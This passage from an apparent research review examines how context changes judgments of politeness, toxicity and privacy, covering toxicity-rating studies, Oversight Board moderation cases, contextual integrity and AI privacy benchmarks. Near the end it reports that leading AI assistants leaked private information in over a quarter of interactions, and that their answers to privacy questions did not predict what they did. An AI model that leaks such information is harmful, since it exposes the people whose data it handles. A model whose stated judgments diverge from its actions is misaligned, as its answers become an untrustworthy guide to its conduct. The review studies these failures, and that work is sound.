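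The gap between 0.157 and 0.698 overstates how much knowing the relationship helps. Perspective detects toxicity, and the annotators had skipped messages that would offend anyone. The other model had also trained on thousands of these annotators' judgments. A fair comparison would train the same model with and without information about the relationship. The table does show that a toxicity filter is a poor way to check manners.

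Even the best model had only a shallow knowledge of relationships. It did better with bosses, students and doctors, whose conversations stay within narrower limits, than with friends and siblings, whose teasing it had to distinguish from cruelty. The model judged family messages badly when the researchers removed all family relationships from the training data, but it did much better without examples from the workplace. This difference suggests that it had mainly learned which topics belong in which settings.

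These models are tiny by 2026 standards, and a label such as "sibling" gives little information about a relationship. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) argues that as two people get to know each other, their own history matters more and their social roles less. For example, one pair of sisters may joke about a divorce in the family, while another pair would never mention one.

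### Recent models and a couple's history

In *Words Like Knives*, Shen, Yerukola and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can use this kind of history. A mother who tells her daughter "You should spend more time at home with me" may be controlling or grieving, depending on what has happened between them. The researchers used GPT-4 to generate 5,772 conversations between friends, relatives and partners, each with two backstories that made the same character look better or worse.

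For 120 of the conversations, 91 people rated how problematic each remark was, each of them seeing only one kind of backstory. With the unfavorable backstory, raters found the same individual remarks more problematic by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the character's communication as a whole by just over half. The effect on single remarks is modest, so many verdicts presumably didn't change with the backstory.

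Three models then rated the same remarks, first alone, then with the conversation, and finally with the backstory as well. The right answers in each case came from people who had read everything. With unfavorable backstories, the models' F1 scores, in percent, were:

| Model | Remark alone | With the conversation | With the conversation and backstory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.6 | 43.0 | 45.6 |
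| Llama 4 | 43.8 | 52.8 | 37.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42.1 | 45.3 | 37.4 |

The conversation helped all three models, but adding the backstory made two of them worse than they had been with the remark alone. When the backstory was favorable, adding it didn't significantly change any model's performance. More information would never make an ideal checker worse, so Llama 4 and Gemini must have used the backstory badly. Shen and colleagues suggest that the models may have treated it as an excuse for hurtful remarks. The study's error analysis points the other way, since both models rated the remarks as more problematic than people did. They seem to have given too much weight to the character's past bad behavior when judging the current remark.

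All three models are out of date, and the conversations were simulated. The human raters agreed only moderately with each other, at 0.34 to 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance, which limits how well any model could score. But the experiment shows that giving a checker the relevant context is not enough if it weighs that context wrongly.

Newer models still have some trouble when polite words carry an impolite meaning. In *The Mask of Civility*, Zhang, Xiang and Liu (2026) had six models, including GPT-5.1, sort 100 Chinese dialogues into polite, impolite and mock polite. In one dialogue, a man arrives late at a barbecue restaurant, and a friend says that for someone so busy to come at all is a great mark of respect. Accuracy ranged from 70% to 91%, depending on the model and its instructions. One model whose errors the researchers examined tended to mistake mock politeness for real politeness,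 though less often when the instructions explained that mock politeness involves a mismatch, such as between the words and the situation. Every dialogue came with some context, so the study cannot show how much the context helped.

Sometimes the information a checker lacks is the speaker's real opinion. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, had a recent OpenAI model sort remarks by Brown and Levinson's politeness strategies. It matched human labels on 91% of 43 remarks that another model had rewritten to fit the strategies, but on only 70% of 135 pieces of feedback about things like recitals and presentations. It recognized all 31 blunt comments but only one of 14 hints.

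Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the human annotators, who knew the speaker's true opinion when they labeled the feedback. "It was interesting" is a hint if the speaker was bored and a plain report if the speaker was interested. This explanation is plausible but untested. The 43 rewritten remarks were also easier, because they included only remarks that two researchers had agreed on. Rerunning the judge with the speaker's opinion included would show how much of the gap comes from leaving it out.

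The feedback came from *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025), which studied the opposite task, writing polite comments. Zhao and Hawkins told people and three language models how good a performance was, from zero to three hearts, and, in most cases, whether the speaker wanted to be informative, kind or both. Human evaluators preferred the models' comments to the human ones in 66% of trials, although the models hedged in places where people would have been warm. The two studies used different models and tasks, so their results do not directly compare writing with checking. But the writers were told the speaker's opinion, whereas Li's judge had to infer it from the comment.

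## Online comments judged with and without the conversation

Researchers who study online moderation have collected several random samples of comments. These give a better idea of how often context changes a verdict than hand-picked messages do. Raters usually judge whether a comment is toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave the discussion. The context is often just the parent comment, which is the one being replied to.

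### The first controlled test

Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) reported the first controlled test in *Toxicity Detection*. They drew 250 random comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. One group of crowd workers saw only the comment, and a separate group also saw the comment it replied to and the thread's title. Three people in each group judged every comment, and the researchers averaged each group's ratings and rounded the result to toxic or not toxic.

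Raters without context found 11 comments toxic, and raters with context found 16. Nine comments became toxic with context and four stopped being toxic, so 13 labels (5.2%) changed. Raters found one reply containing the words "Pigs Are People Too" toxic only when they could see that it answered a question about a user being a lesbian.

Context may not explain every flip, because two groups of three people will sometimes disagree even when they have the same information. The study had no second group without context, so it is unclear how often this happens. Pavlopoulos and colleagues report that the overall increase in toxicity was statistically significant, but there were only 13 flips. If flips in both directions were equally likely, at least nine of the 13 would be from non-toxic to toxic about 13% of the time.

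The researchers then collected labels for 20,000 other comments, half judged without context and half with it. The toxic share was 0.6% without context (59 comments) and 1.5% with it (151 comments). No comment was judged both ways, so these figures don't show how often context changes a comment's label, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The procedure might explain part of it. Workers in early trials had tended to ignore the context, so the researchers also asked workers whether the parent comment was less toxic than the reply, more toxic or equally toxic. That question may have made them look harder for toxicity in the reply.

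### What a 5% flip rate can hide

The flip rate of 5.2% is a poor measure of how much context matters, because most comments are harmless with or without it, and they account for nearly all of the labels that stayed the same. Only seven of the 250 comments were labelled toxic by both groups. If the labels given with context are correct, the raters without it caught seven of the 16 toxic comments, a recall of 44%, and raised four false alarms. They were right on 94.8% of the comments, but someone who approved every comment unread would have been right on 93.6%.

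The share of violations that a context-blind checker misses depends on how common violations are:

share missed = (comments toxic only in context) / (all comments toxic in context) = 3.6% / 6.4% = 56%

The larger sample supports the same conclusion. Assuming that its two halves contained similar comments, raters without context flagged 59 comments for every 151 that were toxic in context. Their recall was therefore at most 39%, which would require every flag to be correct. At these rates, a site with a million comments would have about 15,000 that were toxic in context, and raters without context would find at most 6,000 of them.

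Pavlopoulos and colleagues found no evidence that context helped computer programs detect toxic comments. They scored each program by how often it ranked a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 50%. BERT, a standard language model at the time, scored 75.9% without the parent comment, and versions that could read the parent scored between 73% and 75%. Perspective API, the toxicity filter that did badly on the messages of Jurgens and colleagues, rose from 79.3% to 81.9% with the parent comment, but the difference was not statistically significant.

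The researchers attribute the lack of improvement to the rarity of comments whose label depends on context. Such comments are rare overall, but they made up more than half of the toxic comments in the sample of 250. Since the score gives toxic comments as much weight as harmless ones, there should have been plenty of room to improve. A likelier explanation is that the programs had too few toxic comments to learn from, only about 90 in the training data labeled in context. The test data had about 30, so the study could also have missed a moderate improvement.

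### News comments moved the other way

Some of the same researchers repeated the comparison a year later. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) used 10,000 comments from Civil Comments, an archive of discussions on news sites. Earlier raters had judged these comments without context, and five new raters judged each one with the parent comment visible. One example in the paper is "Keep the hell out", which looks hostile until one learns that somebody had asked for the title of "that 'hell out' movie".

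The proportion of raters who found a comment toxic stayed the same for 66.1% of comments, fell for 24.3% and rose for 9.6%. When the researchers reduced the ratings to toxic or not toxic, 5.3% of the labels changed, almost the same rate as on Wikipedia. Xenos and colleagues describe the fall in toxicity as consistent with the 2020 study, but in that study context led raters to find more comments toxic.

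Yue and Vance (2026) later reanalyzed nearly all of these news comments in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, counting a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters judged it toxic. The toxic share was 7.2% when raters didn't see the parent comment and 1.2% when they did. So at most one in six of the comments judged toxic without the parent were also judged toxic with it.

| Comments | Toxic without context | Toxic with context | Labels that flipped |
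|---|---|---|---|
| 250 from Wikipedia | 4.4% | 6.4% | 5.2% |
| 20,000 from Wikipedia, half judged each way | 0.6% | 1.5% | Unknown |
| About 10,000 from news sites | 7.2% | 1.2% | 5.3% |

The last row combines two analyses that must have used different cutoffs, since a fall of six points requires at least 6% of labels to flip. Even so, raters without context clearly made different errors on the two kinds of site, missing many violations on Wikipedia but mostly raising false alarms on the news sites. A flip rate of about 5% doesn't show which error to expect.

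It is unclear how much of this difference comes from the websites themselves. The two sets of ratings for the news comments came from different people. By Yue and Vance's count, most comments in the archive had only four original raters, so two votes were enough to label a comment toxic, whereas three of the five new raters had to agree. The higher threshold alone would somewhat lower the share of comments labeled toxic.

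Xenos and colleagues also found that showing Perspective the parent comment reduced its errors only on comments where context had noticeably changed the human ratings. They then trained another model to predict, from the comment alone, how much context would change the ratings. The 250 comments it ranked as most sensitive to context included more sensitive ones than a random 250. So a program that sees only the comment can sometimes identify comments that need context, which would let moderators look up the conversation only when it is likely to matter.

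### Why the labels changed

In *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021) investigated why labels change when raters see the conversation. They used tweets that the same group of raters had labeled twice, first without context and three months later with one to five earlier tweets from the conversation. The label changed for 1,070 tweets (12%), and 81% of these went from toxic to harmless.

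One of the three researchers read all 1,070 tweets whose label flipped and sorted them by cause. In 55% of cases, a rater needed the context to reach the right label. In another 21% the first label was wrong whatever the context, and in 10% the second label was. The remaining 14% were unclear even with the conversation, so the choice of label was arbitrary. By this count, context mattered for about 6.6% of all the tweets, although 12% had flipped.

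Many of the cases where context helped involved people swearing for emphasis. One person swore while complaining about biting into a breakfast pastry and finding eggs and cheese. Raters who saw only a fragment of the story took it as abuse.

The other categories depend heavily on one reader's judgment. For example, a tweet called a man "a disgusting excuse for a human", and raters found it toxic until they saw earlier tweets accusing a president of sexual assault. The researcher counted the second label as a mistake because, in the researcher's view, the tweet was toxic either way. But the raters may have understood the tweet and thought that the accusation justified the insult. If so, they disagreed with the researcher about the norm, and more tweets from the conversation would not settle the disagreement.

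### Ambiguity and disagreement

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, proposed a way to measure ambiguity and disagreement separately. Ambiguity means a rater is unsure how to judge a comment, perhaps because it could be a joke. Disagreement means raters reach different verdicts, even if each is certain. A rater can learn from more context whether the comment was a joke, but not whether jokes of that kind are acceptable.

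A single rating cannot distinguish ambiguity from disagreement, so Chen and Zhang asked each rater to mark the whole range of toxicity ratings that would be acceptable for a comment. Ambiguity is the average width of these ranges. If rater i marks a range from lᵢ to uᵢ and there are N raters, then

ambiguity = (1/N) Σᵢ (uᵢ − lᵢ)

Disagreement depends on how much the ranges overlap. Wide ranges overlap more by chance, so Chen and Zhang subtract the overlap expected if the other rater had placed a range of the same width at random. Suppose one rater marks 0.2 to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 and another marks 0.6 to 0.8. Ambiguity is only 0.2, but disagreement is high because the ranges don't overlap. If both raters mark 0.2 to 0.8, ambiguity is 0.6, but they agree completely on the range.

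Chen and Zhang tested two ways to help raters judge 50 comments from the Wikipedia data of Pavlopoulos and colleagues. Some raters saw the parent comment. Others saw no parent comment but received five guidelines, which separate participants had written after discussing comments they disagreed about. One of the comments they discussed told somebody to look something up on Google because "You are an adult. lol." One participant already understood the comment and thought it slightly toxic, so a guideline about condescension seems more useful here than the rest of the thread.

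Showing raters the parent comment reduced ambiguity by 25.7% for the tenth of comments that were initially most ambiguous. Showing them the guidelines reduced disagreement by 11.2% for the tenth that initially had the most disagreement. Each group contained only five comments, and extreme scores tend to become less extreme when new raters measure them again. But that tendency can't easily explain why the parent comment significantly reduced only ambiguity and the guidelines significantly reduced only disagreement.

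Applying a remedy to every comment worked less well. When raters saw the parent comment for all 50 comments, ambiguity fell but average disagreement rose by 3.5%, an increase that did not meet the researchers' strict standard for significance. If the increase is real, it may be because people who are sure what a comment means are freer to disagree about whether it is acceptable. Giving everyone the guidelines had no significant effect on either measure. Some guidelines were narrow, such as one exempting statements about policies rather than people, and others left room for new disputes about what counts as condescending.

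Judgments can also depend on whether the rater belongs to the group a post is about. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people, from both members and non-members of each group. Members and non-members disagreed on 27.5% of posts, with non-members more often calling them toxic. Adding a conversation reduced disagreement for posts about Asian and Black people but increased it for the other six groups. The posts and conversations were machine-written, so these rates may not apply to real discussions. Still, the results fit Chen and Zhang's finding that context doesn't reliably produce agreement.

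### A reclaimed slur on Instagram

Slurs pose both problems. Members of a group sometimes reclaim a word that others use to insult them, and the same word can then express pride or contempt. The Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) concerns a post about reclaiming such words. The Board is an outside body that reviews and can overturn moderation decisions by Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook.

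In November 2021 an Instagram account about queer life in Arab culture posted a series of pictures, each showing an Arabic word that people use to insult effeminate men. In a caption in Arabic and English, the user said they did not "condone or encourage" such language and wanted to reclaim its power. Meta banned slurs but allowed people to use them in an empowering way or quote them to condemn them, if their intent was clear.

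Five moderators, all fluent in Arabic, reviewed the post. The first left it up, the second removed it, and the third restored it after the user appealed. After another complaint, a fourth removed it again, and a fifth rejected the user's second appeal. Three of the five made the wrong decision, even though the caption stated the fact that should have decided the case. Meta later accepted that the post was allowed and restored it, but only because an employee happened to flag it for review.

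Meta could not explain the errors because it did not require moderators to record their reasons. The moderators may have looked only at the words in the pictures, in which case they needed to see or read more of the post, including the caption. Or they may have misunderstood the exceptions, since Meta's internal guidance was in English, and needed a clearer rule. The Oversight Board recommended translating the guidance into the moderators' own dialects of Arabic.

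In a later case the moderators had much less context. The Oversight Board's *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina* describes a poem that an Instagram user posted across eight images in January 2025. An automated system flagged the second image because it contained two slurs, and a moderator who could see only that image removed it. A second reviewer upheld the removal. The whole poem criticized Argentina's government and people who would not protest on behalf of vulnerable groups. The Board concluded that without the other images it was "virtually impossible" to recognize the slurs as permissible, and told Meta to show moderators the entire post. Meta's guidance also discouraged moderators from inferring intent, so they might have removed the image even if they had seen the whole poem.

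During the Arabic case, organizations that represent LGBTQIA+ people also warned Board members against declaring any word fully reclaimed. Some listeners will hear an insult whatever the speaker meant. A caption can establish the speaker's intent, but moderators still need a rule about whether intent or the listener's reaction matters more.

### Language models as moderators

Language models now make some of these decisions. Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026) describes Reddit's Rules Hub, which uses AI to judge whether posts violate the "intent" of a community's rules. Reddit tested it in more than 700 communities, where volunteer moderators could review suspected violations themselves or let the system remove them.

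*Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025) reports a test of large language models on 4,500 Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian comments from YouTube and TikTok. Adding a two-sentence description of the video raised the models' recall by 12 percentage points on average. Sometimes the commenters discussed topics the description didn't cover.

On Reddit, conversation has helped less. *PluRule*, by Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, tests whether a model can identify which rule a comment breaks, if any, using 13,371 rule violations from 1,989 communities. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 55.0 out of 100 when it saw only the comment and 57.7 with the most helpful version of the full context. Another model, Jev, gained 12.35 points on comments from large communities when it received relevant precedents as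 well as the rules. The two results come from different models and aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that seeing how a community has applied its rules may help a model more than seeing the rest of the thread.

Context can also make a model's errors worse. Yue and Vance tested Claude Haiku 5.5, a recent Anthropic model, on 1.25 million news comments. Among comments that human raters considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" or a related form such as "your", and 51% of those with four or more such words. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. To test whether the word itself was partly responsible, the researchers changed "you" to "they" in clearly harmless replies at least two levels down a thread. Haiku's flag rate fell from 28.4% to 19.5%.

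Replies deeper in a thread contain more second-person words, so Haiku rated them as more toxic, although the human labels showed toxicity declining slightly with depth. Haiku's error grew when it also saw the parent comment, even though the parent could have helped it recognize "you" as an ordinary way to address the previous speaker. Among replies, Haiku's estimate of the change in toxicity per level exceeded the human estimate by 1.29 percentage points without the parent and by 1.59 with it. In a separate test without the parent, telling Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic also increased the error.

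Seeing the parent comment also affected people and models in opposite ways. Among raters who saw only the replies, a reply to a toxic comment was 2.48 times as likely to be judged toxic as a reply to a civil one. Among raters who also saw the parent, the ratio was 3.36. Haiku's ratio fell from 1.46 to 1.24 when it saw the parent. One possible explanation for Haiku's drop is that an unpleasant reply looks milder beside an unpleasant comment. Human raters who saw the parent were apparently more likely to see the two as part of the same quarrel.

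Models also still have difficulty with reclaimed slurs. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight models and Perspective on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs. They compared the results with the judgments of people from the groups the slurs target. Agreement ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the level expected by chance. One moderation model, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. Most of the models were about two years old, so newer ones may do better.

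Supplying definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use improved some models and made others worse. It had a clearer effect on the models' explanations, which began to repeat the wording of the definitions. The F1 score of ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, rose from 0.45 to 0.64 when the researchers added a statement that reclaimed language was allowed. But the model became more lenient toward derogatory posts as well as reclaimed ones, so it may have missed more real abuse.

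The comparison was slightly unfair to the models because the human annotators were first asked to suppose that the author belonged to the group, while the models' basic prompt only described the task. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), which introduced the 300 posts, reports that models tend to treat authors as outsiders. Telling them who the author is might therefore correct many of their errors. The paper opposes using software to predict authors' identities for this purpose because that would support surveillance.

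## Which transfers of personal information people accept

Privacy norms concern what people pass on about each other, and they depend on context, as politeness and toxicity norms do. A patient expects a doctor to discuss a diagnosis with a specialist but would be appalled if the doctor discussed it with a neighbor.

In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Helen Nissenbaum (2019) defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. Many people instead equate it with secrecy or with control over their own data. Under her theory, called contextual integrity, a tenant who gives a landlord details of their finances hasn't given up any privacy, because people expect landlords to ask. A friend who tells others about the state of someone's marriage has violated that person's privacy, even if what they say is true.

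A flow of personal information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the social domain it belongs to, such as healthcare or education. Nissenbaum calls these domains "contexts", a narrower use of the word than one that covers all the outside facts that affect a verdict. A complete description of a flow has five elements: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information passes, such as with the subject's consent, in confidence, for money, or because a law requires it. Researchers have since used these elements to test how AI assistants handle private information.

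### One diagnosis, five changes

Suppose a family doctor tells a neurologist, in confidence, that their patient Maria has epilepsy. Each later row of the table changes one element of this flow.

| Element changed | Flow | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | The family doctor tells Maria's neurologist, in confidence, that she has epilepsy | Appropriate |
| Sender | Maria's priest, who heard about it in confession, tells the neurologist | Violation |
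| Recipient | The doctor tells Maria's employer | Violation |
| Subject | The doctor tells the neurologist about the epilepsy of someone the neurologist doesn't treat | Violation |
| Type of information | The doctor tells the neurologist that Maria is behind on her rent | Violation |
| Transmission principle | The doctor sells the diagnosis to the neurologist | Violation |

These verdicts are guesses about what most people in Europe or North America would expect. A checker given only the other four elements could not tell any of the violations from the proper referral. Nissenbaum therefore asks for all five, though she accepts shortcuts in familiar settings. In a hospital, for instance, one can usually assume that the subject is the patient.

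A second change can make the transfer acceptable again. The doctor may tell Maria's employer about her epilepsy if Maria has asked for a letter to support a change of duties. A checker therefore can't just flag every transfer to a recipient on a fixed list.

The transmission principle is the easiest element to overlook. In the earlier example of the forwarded address, the checker had information about who sent what to whom, but not about whether the customer had asked. Nissenbaum's example is a video camera on a public street. People there can see which passers-by are looking at them but not who is watching through the camera, even if, as its owner may argue, any passer-by could see the same people.

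### Measuring the weight of each element

Martin and Shilton (2016), in *Putting mobile application privacy in context*, note that people exaggerate their concern when asked about privacy directly and struggle to explain which details influence their judgments. Martin and Shilton instead used a factorial vignette survey, in which each respondent rates a few dozen short scenarios, or vignettes, with details that a computer picks at random from lists.

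In one scenario, someone updates a to-do list on a scheduling app. The app store company collects the phone's contact list, stores it for less than a week and uses it to show ads to the person's friends. The next scenario might have a different app, company, kind of data or use. In all, 1,915 people gave 77,480 ratings.

Random selection lets researchers separate the elements. In real life, doctors mostly receive medical facts and banks mostly receive financial ones, so it is hard to tell whether people are reacting to the recipient or to the information. In a factorial survey, each recipient appears with roughly the same mix of information and uses. If the average ratings of two recipients differ by more than chance would explain, the recipients must be the reason. Researchers usually estimate all the differences together with an equation such as

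rating = a + b(recipient) + c(type) + d(use) + error

where a is the expected rating of a reference scenario, and b, c and d are the points that each alternative detail adds or subtracts.

These weights depend on which details the researchers put on the lists. If they added a stalker to the possible recipients, the recipient would seem to matter more. Unless the researchers add terms for combinations of details, a simple sum also misses rules such as one that lets an employer learn of an illness only at the patient's request.

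Omitting an element from a description can also change whether people accept a flow. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of Privacy Regulation* (Apthorpe, Varghese and Feamster, 2019) surveyed 195 American parents about data that internet-connected toys collect from children. The survey's 1,056 flows combined toys, types of information, recipients and conditions. Parents generally found flows unacceptable when the description gave no condition, but accepted equivalent flows with a condition from the US law on children's online privacy, such as parental consent. Conditions about notice and consent raised acceptance more than promises of confidentiality or security.

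### What happened to "sensitive" information

A checker could try to save effort by ranking types of information by sensitivity and guarding only the most sensitive. Pew Research Center's *Americans Consider Certain Kinds of Data to be More Sensitive than Others* reports that Americans considered Social Security numbers the most sensitive and put their media tastes and purchasing habits among the least. About half rated the content of their phone calls, emails and texts "very sensitive".

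Martin and Nissenbaum (2016), in *Measuring Privacy*, revisited such ratings with a factorial survey of 569 people that varied who received the information and how they used it. Whether a transfer of "sensitive" information met people's expectations depended heavily on both. They also report that the relative importance of different types of information changed with the recipient and the use, so a single ranking cannot be right for every transfer. For example, a Social Security number is unremarkable on a tax return, while a seemingly harmless shopping list becomes sensitive when a store uses it to work out which customers are pregnant, as the American retailer Target did.

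The study also tested privacy researcher Alan Westin's well-known division of the public into privacy "fundamentalists", "pragmatists" and the "unconcerned". This division supported a policy of giving people notice and letting them choose, since the groups seemed to want different things. In Martin and Nissenbaum's survey, even the unconcerned rated the scenarios, on average, as failing to meet their expectations, and all three groups largely agreed on what counted as a violation. The agreement is stronger evidence than the average, which depends on how many unpleasant scenarios the researchers wrote. Martin and Shilton similarly found that people's general attitudes to privacy only weakly predicted their judgments of particular scenarios. Details about who receives the information and how they use it would probably be more useful to a checker than how much the subject cares about privacy.

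The type of information still matters. Schoenebeck, Goray and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitive Inferences in Targeted Advertising*, found that no ad topic was sensitive or harmless for everyone. People were generally more comfortable with ads matched to the page they were reading than with ads matched to them personally. For some particularly sensitive topics, though, matching ads to the page instead of the person made no difference to their comfort.

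### Coordinates and places

*What Is It About Location?* (Martin and Nissenbaum, 2020) used the same method to study tracking in public. In the main survey, about 1,500 people from a panel that represents the US population rated scenarios from −100 ("Definitely Not OK") to +100 ("Definitely OK"). In one scenario, an employer gets location data from a mapping app and uses it to find out whether someone was at a liquor store.

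One group of respondents saw only details like these. A second group also learned how long the tracking lasted, and a third learned both the duration and what the recipient was trying to infer, such as whether the person had a drinking problem.

The recipient affected the rating most. In the first group, replacing a commercial service such as Yelp with the FBI raised the rating by about 46 points, other things being equal. Replacing a restaurant with a voting site lowered it by 14 points, and changing how the data was collected shifted it by at most 8.

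But the FBI's advantage over the commercial service depended on what the description left out. The FBI's average rating was about zero in the first group, −11 in the second and −36 in the third, while the commercial service's stayed near −47 in all three. A checker given only who was tracking whom would therefore record a much larger difference between the two than one also given what they hoped to learn.

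The comparison between coordinates and named places comes from two smaller surveys on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. In a pilot with 1,200 people, ratings for "GPS" and "location" did not differ detectably. Substituting a street address or a city, which are less precise, raised the rating by only 6 to 8 points. In a follow-up, about 300 people rated scenarios that mentioned either location data alone or location data with a named place, such as a school or a hospital.

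| Recipient or source of the data | Location data alone | With a named place |
|---|---|---|
| FBI (recipient) | +30 | +12 |
| City emergency services (recipient) | +38 | +14 |
| Mapping app (source) | +25 | −7 |
| Social media (source) | +17 | −4 |
| Phone signal (source) | +8 | −4 |

For all three sources, the average changed from acceptable to unacceptable. Martin and Nissenbaum attribute this to the meaning of the place, but the longer scenario also added a purpose. In the shorter version, someone only acquired location data, while in the longer one they also used it to figure out whether a person was at the place. Some or all of the drop may come from learning that somebody was trying to find a person. A third version that included the search but no particular place would separate the two explanations.

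Nissenbaum's theory predicts that naming the place will matter. People have norms about who may know that someone visited a clinic or a church, but none about latitude and longitude. Similarly, an electrical pulse in a computer means nothing to most people until they learn that it was a click in a search for syphilis. Nissenbaum sees this as a problem for her theory, because a transfer of data can't violate a norm if none applies to it, and companies collect vast amounts of data in such uninterpreted forms.

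A compliance checker can also give different verdicts on two accurate descriptions of the same flow. A company that writes "we share location data" may get a milder verdict than one that writes "we tell advertisers which clinics people visit". A full record doesn't necessarily help, because a checker can identify the clinic from a log of coordinates only if it looks up the address.

A checker also can't assume that missing details always make people more lenient. When the location scenarios didn't mention a duration, the average rating was the same as for a few minutes of tracking, as if respondents had assumed the tracking would be brief. When consent wasn't mentioned in the toy study, parents seem to have assumed there was none. Ratings in the pilot also differed by grammatical person, averaging −35 for scenarios about "you" and −27 for scenarios about "a person".

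### Whether five elements are enough

Anupam Datta, who helped Nissenbaum formalize the theory, has urged her to add the recipient's use of the information as a sixth element. American privacy rules for health and finance often refer to use. Nissenbaum writes that she is increasingly persuaded, partly because a company can get data by buying the firm that holds it, even when rules restrict transfers between the two.

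Another option is to treat use as part of the transmission principle. Apthorpe and colleagues did this with conditions such as "if the information is used to protect a child's safety". *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (Engelmann and Nissenbaum, 2025) lists purpose among the factors in contextual integrity. However use is classified, it comes after the transfer, so a checker who sees only the transfer has to guess at it, as auditors do when they review who opened a patient's record.

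### Overlapping and uncertain domains

Social domains also overlap. A fitness app belongs to both healthcare and commerce, and a doctor may also be a patient's friend. Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, admits that "context" is "mercilessly ambiguous". In 2012 the White House proposed that companies should handle personal data consistently with the context in which consumers provide it. Some companies' comments implied that the context was their own business model, in which case their practices would determine what customers could expect. Nissenbaum argues that "context" should mean a social domain, with its own roles, purposes and values.

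That answers the companies well, but it doesn't settle which domain a fitness app belongs to. Nissenbaum's discussion of inference helps a little. People may accept that an app records their weight and exercise, but that doesn't mean the app may treat a prediction of heart disease the same way, since people expect doctors to keep such information confidential. Under her theory, the norms for the doctor who is also a friend depend on the capacity in which each person acts. A checker would need to know whether the patient was confiding in a friend or consulting a doctor, and the patient may not have been sure.

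When a technology is so new that no established norm applies, Nissenbaum recommends describing the information flow by its five elements and judging it directly by its effects on people's interests, on ethical and political values, and on the purposes of the domain. She concedes that this is slow and uncertain, but argues that any account of privacy based on social norms has the same difficulty.

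In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Diamantis considers the uncertainty more serious. He quotes James Rule's objection that conscientious analysts could apply the theory to the same facts and reach different conclusions. For new technologies, the conclusion depends heavily on what they are compared to. Scholars have compared search engines to public libraries, which keep borrowers' records confidential, but a search company's lawyers could propose a less demanding comparison. Diamantis predicts that companies, which have more money and litigation experience than the people who sue them, would use this freedom to erode privacy over time. His prediction concerns courts, but Rule's objection applies to any checker.

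### Unjust norms

People can also accept a flow they ought to reject. Where doctors routinely tell a husband his wife's diagnosis before they tell her, the practice conforms to the local norm. Nissenbaum gives established norms the benefit of the doubt because she presumes they reflect a settled compromise between many interests. She acknowledges that critics may call this naive, since a practice may have lasted only because it suits powerful people.

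Nissenbaum replies that old norms get the benefit of the doubt only as a starting point. The same questions about interests, values and purposes apply to them as to new practices. Medical confidentiality does well on this test, because patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or stay away. The test also permits exceptions, such as reporting an infectious disease to health officials against the patient's wishes. She hopes that such analysis will expose unjust conventions as readily as it defends good ones, but she doesn't claim that it must.

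Diamantis complains that Nissenbaum and her regular coauthors have hardly responded to published critics. His evidence is a citation count, which shows little about whether they have answered the critics' arguments. Nissenbaum's 2019 article does briefly address the objection about power.

He cites a criticism by Nora McDonald and Andrea Forte that an analysis based on norms can overlook the needs of vulnerable people. Survey averages can overlook them too. Most respondents may see no harm in a hospital telling a patient's family where the patient is, but a patient hiding from a violent relative has good reason to object. In their location study, Martin and Nissenbaum deliberately set aside whether the norms they measured were legitimate. A checker that learned from such ratings could predict what most people would accept, but it would also repeat the majority's mistakes.

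## AI assistants that handle private information

An AI assistant with access to someone's email, calendar and notes has to apply privacy norms whenever it sends a message for them, deciding what information to share and with whom. Several tests measure how well language models make these decisions. In some, the same models also judge such decisions, which gives fairly direct evidence on whether checking compliance with privacy norms is easier than complying with them.

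### One case in three forms

PrivacyLens (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for these tests. Its 493 cases are all improper transfers of personal information, and each begins as a list of the five elements of an information flow. In one case, John sends Emily a private message about a crisis in the family of his friend Michael, who is competing with her for the same job. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) later reused this case in *CIDER*.

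PrivacyLens tests a model on each case in three ways. The model first says whether the transfer would be acceptable, then answers the same question after reading a short story with named characters and some background. Finally, it receives a user's instruction and a record of what an assistant has already looked up, and takes the last step, such as writing the message. In John's case, the instruction might be to send Emily his news, and the model would fail if it mentioned Michael's crisis.

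Models did worse when they had to act than when they answered questions. According to the summary in *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026), the leading models of 2024 leaked private information in over 25% of interactions, and their answers did not reliably predict their actions.

Every transfer in PrivacyLens is improper, so a model that answered "no" to every privacy question would get a perfect score without understanding any of the cases. Some of the difference between answers and actions could therefore come from models being cautious when someone asks them about privacy.

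### Judging and acting on matched cases

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *MPCI-Bench*, avoided this problem by using pairs. Each of their 1,026 pairs has one photo and two situations in which someone might share it, one proper and one improper. For example, a photographer might send a picture of a festival-goer in traditional dress to a cultural archive, or to an employer screening job applicants. GPT-4o wrote the cases and judged whether the stories fitted their labels, and people who reviewed 50 of the stories mostly agreed with its judgments.

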